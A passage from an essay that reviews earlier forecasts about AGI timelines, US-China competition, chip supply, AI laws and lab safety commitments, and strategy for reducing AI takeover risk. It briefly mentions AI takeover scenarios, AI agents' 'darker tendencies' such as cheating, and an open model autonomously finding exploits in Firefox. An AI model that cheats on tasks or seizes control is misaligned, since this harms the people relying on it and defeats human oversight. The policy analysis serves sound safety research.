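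| Chance, given no AI takeover (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
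| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's reasoning for the top row explains why the middle date does best. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of dominating the world and, if it does, a 22% risk of a coup or something like it. She gives China a 10% chance of dominating and, if it does, a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The combined risk is about 24%. For 2035, she lowers the American coup risk to 10% but raises China's chance of dominating to 30%, for a total of about 20%. For 2045, she raises China's chance to 50%, which outweighs any further improvement in the United States.

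Dividing the 2035 values by the 2027 values gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill, so they estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and roughly 55–90% more than on long ones. The upper end of the second range looks too high, because Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her estimate from 93% to about 75%.

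Taylor and MacAskill agree on the ranking of the middle date but on almost nothing else. Taylor's figures are three to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more optimistic about whose values will count. They call some of the inputs "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The 30–50% is best treated as a placeholder, but the argument for including the value of the future doesn't depend on the exact number.

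If the estimate is right, the future is worth 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. If both scenarios were equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.5 points there. But suppose a researcher could achieve 2 points in 2027 and 1 point in 2035, and thinks 2035 is three times as likely. Weighted by likelihood and the value of the future, the relative benefit of focusing on 2035 is 4.5 (1 × 1.5 × 3), compared with 2 for 2027.

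MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably pass the test and should focus on shorter timelines. Funders probably don't pass it, because if AI arrives in 2027, good people are scarcer than money and nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in so little time. With longer to go, funders can build up organisations gradually, and a slower transition might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety. Both groups should look further ahead, perhaps to 2045, if their work is meant to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, because civilisation is more likely to survive to enjoy the improvement if AI arrives later.

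In his founder example, Campos thought funders especially needed to take more risks on short timelines, but Forethought gives reasons to think extra money does least on those timelines. Its argument is weaker for a small grant to a new organisation than for a fortune, because a few capable people might be able to use a small grant immediately.

Growth is another reason to wait. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and if that continued, its resources would multiply by two to six in the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other philanthropists would also have eight more years to notice the problem, which would leave fewer neglected opportunities.

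### The case for leaning early

Delaney considered both sides and concluded that the reasons to focus on shorter timelines seem a bit stronger. He suggested planning around the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. That date is around the start of 2029 for Kokotajlo and some time in the 2030s for Ord, so people with different forecasts would still plan around different dates.

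He leans toward planning for an early date partly because it is easier to see how AGI might be built in the next few years, and by whom, than to guess what will matter after a long slump and a change of technology. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to help, so each counts for more. Someone who prepares for an early date can also change plans if it passes, whereas someone who prepared for a late date has no time to adjust if AGI comes sooner. The case for planning for a later date is that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later, some international agreements need many steps in sequence, and a later American administration may be more receptive than Trump's.

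The disagreement I find hardest to dismiss concerns the overall level of risk.

Both sides agree that AGI is more dangerous if it comes soon. If the total risk is low, most of it lies in those early scenarios, so people trying to prevent catastrophe should work on them. If the total risk is very high, the early scenarios may be nearly hopeless, and effort does more good in later ones, where there is time to succeed. Two people with the same timelines could therefore choose opposite strategies because they disagree about the total risk.

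A commenter on Ord's essay made a stronger case for the early side, giving a 25% chance that AI would fully automate its own research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AGI comes early. Long-timeline work that compounds can't wait until people know they have the time, contrary to a reader's comment under Delaney's post. For example, people can have the results of ten years of training researchers in 2035 only if the training began by 2025. Delaney makes an exception for community building for this reason. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early AI.

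One of Delaney's readers asked for a grid with concrete projects down the side, timelines across the top and a rough rating of high, medium or low leverage in each cell. Even rough ratings would provide what Yagudin found missing from Campos's table. They would also show any projects that score well on every timeline.

### Work that helps on any timeline

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people should simply choose such a project. In her 2025 post *Enough about AI timelines*, she argued that the risk had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that an intervention is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes it. Her own intervention is an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced models, and she would want it at any level of capability beyond GPT-4.

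Her best observation is that people misuse median AGI dates. She had seen them abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and worse. They assumed work counts only if they finish it before the median date. But a project can do good before it peaks, and by definition there is a 50% chance AGI comes after the median.

Elmore is less convincing about the pause itself. Its supporters might want it on any timeline, but they still have to win it before AGI arrives, so the date matters if a campaign needs until 2031 to succeed. A commenter also disputed that everyone already knows enough, arguing that most of the people who may make the most important decisions don't expect such powerful AI within a decade. The commenter thought careful forecasts had already drawn governments' attention to the risk. Elmore answered that forecasts cause panic and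 lead people to quibble over dates. Brundage's later view is closer to the commenter's.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described a different problem with the robust approach. He had advocated only measures that are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as outside testing of models, better monitoring of the economy and tighter security at the labs, but he concluded that these would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Bolder steps could backfire if the date is wrong. A dramatic demonstration of how people might misuse AI could get policymakers to act, but if the harm did not appear, they might ignore the next warning.

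## How do the forecasts look in December 2026?

Nobody can score the seven forecasts yet. Three apply only if AGI arrives before 2030 and four only if it arrives later, and about three years of the first period remain. (Campos gave no definition of AGI, so someone who thinks the best models of 2026 already qualify could score the first three today, and would probably mark all three correct.)

We can, however, test how he sorted the strategies. He put safety work in China and work with national governments in the later period because he expected China to be stronger and governments more active by then. If either change has already happened, the corresponding work makes sense even for someone who expects AGI in 2028.

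### The companies in front

The post's ranking of likely AGI builders omits Anthropic, which now shares the lead with OpenAI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

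The omission does not weaken the 85% forecast. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and was training large models when Campos wrote, so it counts as an organisation that was already trying. He was also right to doubt most of the start-ups he named. The chief executives of Inflection, Adept and Character left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024.

His reasoning has held up less well. He thought newcomers could not build the necessary expertise within a couple of years. But Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, started in 2023, and in July 2026 its Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Distillation, in which developers train a model on answers from a more capable one, probably explains part of this result. The commentator thezvi judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" in *On Kimi K3*. Distillation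 lets a newcomer benefit from expertise it doesn't have, but it works better for catching up than for taking the lead. The forecast would fail if Moonshot or Elon Musk's xAI, also founded in 2023, built AGI first, since neither company existed in December 2022.

Campos also gave a 90% chance that more companies would be in the race after 2030, and thought it plausible that there would be more than 50. He never said how close to the frontier a company must be to count, so the figure of 50 is hard to check. The number of companies close behind the leaders does seem to be growing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) describes a wider group of Chinese developers increasingly matching DeepSeek, the company that first drew attention to Chinese models. Someone who wants to influence the leaders still has only a few companies to approach, but other companies' safety practices now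 matter too.

### How far behind is China?

Several organizations have estimated the gap in months. Epoch AI compares the best Chinese and American models on its index, where every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder reports an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute for open models, which anyone can download. Most of the leading Chinese models are open.

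| Estimate | Models compared with the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026 | About 8 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | At least 4, with a median guess of 6 |
| British institute, in The Decoder | Open models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |

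Other reports make China look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index for a 2.7% gap between the top models, and China Daily gives about 3%. These figures conflict with the table less than they seem to, because a gap of a few percent can mean a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026, about 5% of a leading model's score the previous December. Epoch AI puts that gap at four months.

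Axios's headline about the American lead was too strong, because front-end coding is a narrow skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

The gap between American and Chinese models may now widen. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. American labs have also become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.AI's next flagship model, planned for November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects to take a year or more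 between major releases instead of six months. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

None of this contradicts Campos's forecast that China is more likely to lead after 2030 than before. His estimate of a 35% chance that China catches up by 2035 also looks reasonable. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China has done well to stay within a year of the United States with so much less computing power.

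The strategy he drew from the forecast is flawed because a developer doesn't have to lead to be dangerous. If an American lab built AGI in 2028 and a Chinese lab followed seven months later, the Chinese lab's precautions would matter in 2029. In a recent offline test, Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, attack Firefox. Working from published security fixes, it found how to break into six recent versions of the browser without human help, at about $1,000 each, though the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome. People who expect AGI soon therefore have a good reason to know Chinese developers now.

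### Chips

Campos gave a 60% chance that compute would still be centralised if AGI came before 2030, and a 90% chance that there would be more suppliers if it came later. Both outcomes seem to be happening, at different stages of the supply chain.

AI chip design is becoming less concentrated. Nvidia has about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), but Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing in their own chips. Shipments of custom chips were on course to grow 44.6% in 2026, against 16.1% for the general-purpose chips Nvidia sells. Google has gone furthest. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next.

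Campos counts a firm as a supplier if it has more than 1% of its own market, and Nvidia and Google clearly do. Epoch AI also tracks Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and says the five together account for the large majority of AI computing power. It has since added the Chinese designer Cambricon to its dataset. Most of the sales data begin in 2023 or 2024, so there is no 2022 baseline for measuring exactly how much the number of suppliers has risen.

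China makes the test easier to pass, because a company that sells only there needs 1% of Chinese sales to qualify, even if its share of world sales is tiny. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese designers had taken more than half of their home market, with Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon all gaining. Campos was right that China would try harder than ever to make its own chips.

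But TSMC of Taiwan makes the custom chips for all five of those American firms, and ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. So anyone who wants safety mechanisms inside chips must now persuade more designers, but a regulator who wants information about large training runs could get most of it from a few owners.

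### Laws

Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030. Since then, several governments have passed laws aimed at the most advanced AI. The American entries below come from The Paypers' November 2026 report on New York's RAISE Act and a July 2026 summary of the Illinois law by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for developers |
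|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

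None of the American laws is strong by Campos's standard, which is airgapping models during training. A company can publish its framework, report every incident on time and still train whatever it likes. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is trivial for the companies the law covers, since they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, but these won't start until 2028.

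The EU comes closest, because its law requires providers to evaluate their most capable models and Campos also counted mandatory tests as strong. But providers have a good deal of freedom over how they run the evaluations and how much risk they accept. Strictly speaking, none of the four is national policy, since three are state laws and Campos treated the EU as a separate case. Congress has passed nothing comparable, so his forecast is doing well.

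Chip restrictions are probably the strongest action any national government has taken. If the Business Times' sources are right, the Commerce Department's rule could delay leading Chinese models by months, and it didn't require the long campaign to change public opinion that Campos thought necessary. It is much harder to say whether the effect is positive. Slowing the followers might give the leaders more time for safety work, if they used it that way. But the rule also makes AI look like the contest between the United States and China that Campos had warned against, and gives Chinese developers less reason to trust American advice on safety.

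### Have governments joined the race?

No publicly known programme has clearly received over $1 billion of government money in one year for a joint AGI project with a lab, which was the test Campos offered Belfield. One might be hidden in a secret budget.

In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Even if the department had spent the full $800 million in one year, its aim was to use AI for defence rather than to bring AGI closer. Campos's wording leaves unclear whether investments by state-backed funds count, such as the stake Abu Dhabi's MGX bought in OpenAI. Such money speeds up research, and a single investment could exceed $1 billion, but an investor mainly wants a return.

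Governments are therefore not yet in the race in the sense Campos meant, but Belfield's description of states steering private companies fits 2026 quite well.

Campos now takes the role of governments seriously. In undated LessWrong comments, posting as simeon_c, he says that if one actor came to dominate through AI, it is still open whether that would be a company or the US government. He sees the disputes between Anthropic and the Defense Department as evidence that an AI company with a meaningful lead has enormous bargaining power. If OpenAI and Anthropic stay level, he thinks the most likely outcome is control by parts of the US government together with a few groups of developers inside the companies. He agrees that a faster transition makes it more likely that a company will dominate. On his view, people who expect AGI soon still have reason to worry most about companies, but they need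 to consider governments too.

### Does the advice to keep quiet still apply?

Campos's advice against publicising AGI risk applied only while governments knew little about AGI. To show how little they knew in 2022, he told von Wendt that very few people at an AI World Summit two months earlier had heard of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. Governments are now better informed. The United States restricts Chinese access to computing power in other countries, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both the United States and China as expressing concern about the risks.

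By its own terms, the advice therefore no longer applies, and Campos acts as if he agrees, although he doesn't retract it in the statements described here. In the LessWrong comments, he asks how *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book about extinction from AI, is doing on the New York Times bestseller list. He also hopes that the organisers of a public experiment with AI agents will draw attention to the agents' "darker tendencies", such as cheating, and not present them as cute. He thinks a pause in AI development could easily become very popular, and that stopping AI deployments might be one of President Trump's most popular moves.

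Campos's worry about what an alarmed government might do still applies, because American and Chinese leaders can fear AI and compete over it anyway. His other recommendation, to talk about the risk of accidents, is the one to follow now.

### Company promises

Corporate governance has had one real success since 2022. The leading companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California and New York then required it by law. evhub had roughly predicted this in the 2023 argument over scaling policies. It suggests that work inside companies and work on laws help each other more than Campos's table implies.

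The promises themselves have been less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics of the company cited this decision in a public statement in November. The decision is good evidence for the doubts Campos expressed in 2023 about voluntary policies.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't yet tell whose account is right. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a breach of trust and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Campos saw a "huge win" in each researcher who came to take the risks seriously, but either way, that win depends on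 the researcher keeping a job that the company can quickly end.

### What Campos thinks now

After founding SaferAI, Campos moved to technical research. He describes his current project as building symbolic world-models, meant to make AI systems safer while they are running. He still has strong views on policy, many of them about how companies measure risk.

Campos argues that people in AI safety use "risk threshold" for two things. One is a measurement that stands in for danger, such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, which risk managers call a key risk indicator. The other is risk tolerance, the amount of harm someone will accept. A company that confuses them can set a limit on the test score without admitting how many deaths it would tolerate. Separating them also allows better rules. For example, Campos suggests that a company could commit to keeping the number of bioterrorists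 who get past its model's safeguards below five a year, and add protections if monitoring shows more. He wants companies to work out how a model might cause harm before they start training it, and to design the tests afterwards.

In his view, scaling policies made the confused version the standard, and nobody could fix it by the time the EU drew up its Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. This is a serious objection to evhub's argument, because if laws copy what companies already do, they also copy the mistakes.

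His opinion of the companies has changed too. In 2022 he took some comfort from the public commitments of OpenAI's and DeepMind's leaders. He now thinks people pay too much attention to lab leaders' values. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to him to have mostly good values. He thinks a leader's willingness to give up power for safety is what matters during the race, because leaders can nearly always gain more power by cutting corners. He says leaders who care about safety will happily fund research that doesn't reduce their power, but problems start when it does.

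That is close to what his LessWrong critic told him in 2022, and it suggests a narrower role for corporate governance. Outsiders can probably persuade a lab to do more safety research, but not to fall behind its competitors.

By this measure, Campos now trusts Google DeepMind slightly more than Anthropic. He accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise not to push the frontier forward, and of concentrating on automating AI research to get there first. He thinks Google, as a large established company, is less likely to grab power on its own and more likely to obey regulators. Google also has the money, chips and staff to build AGI already, so it has less reason to compromise to get them. He praises DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for consistently calling for international institutions to govern AI.
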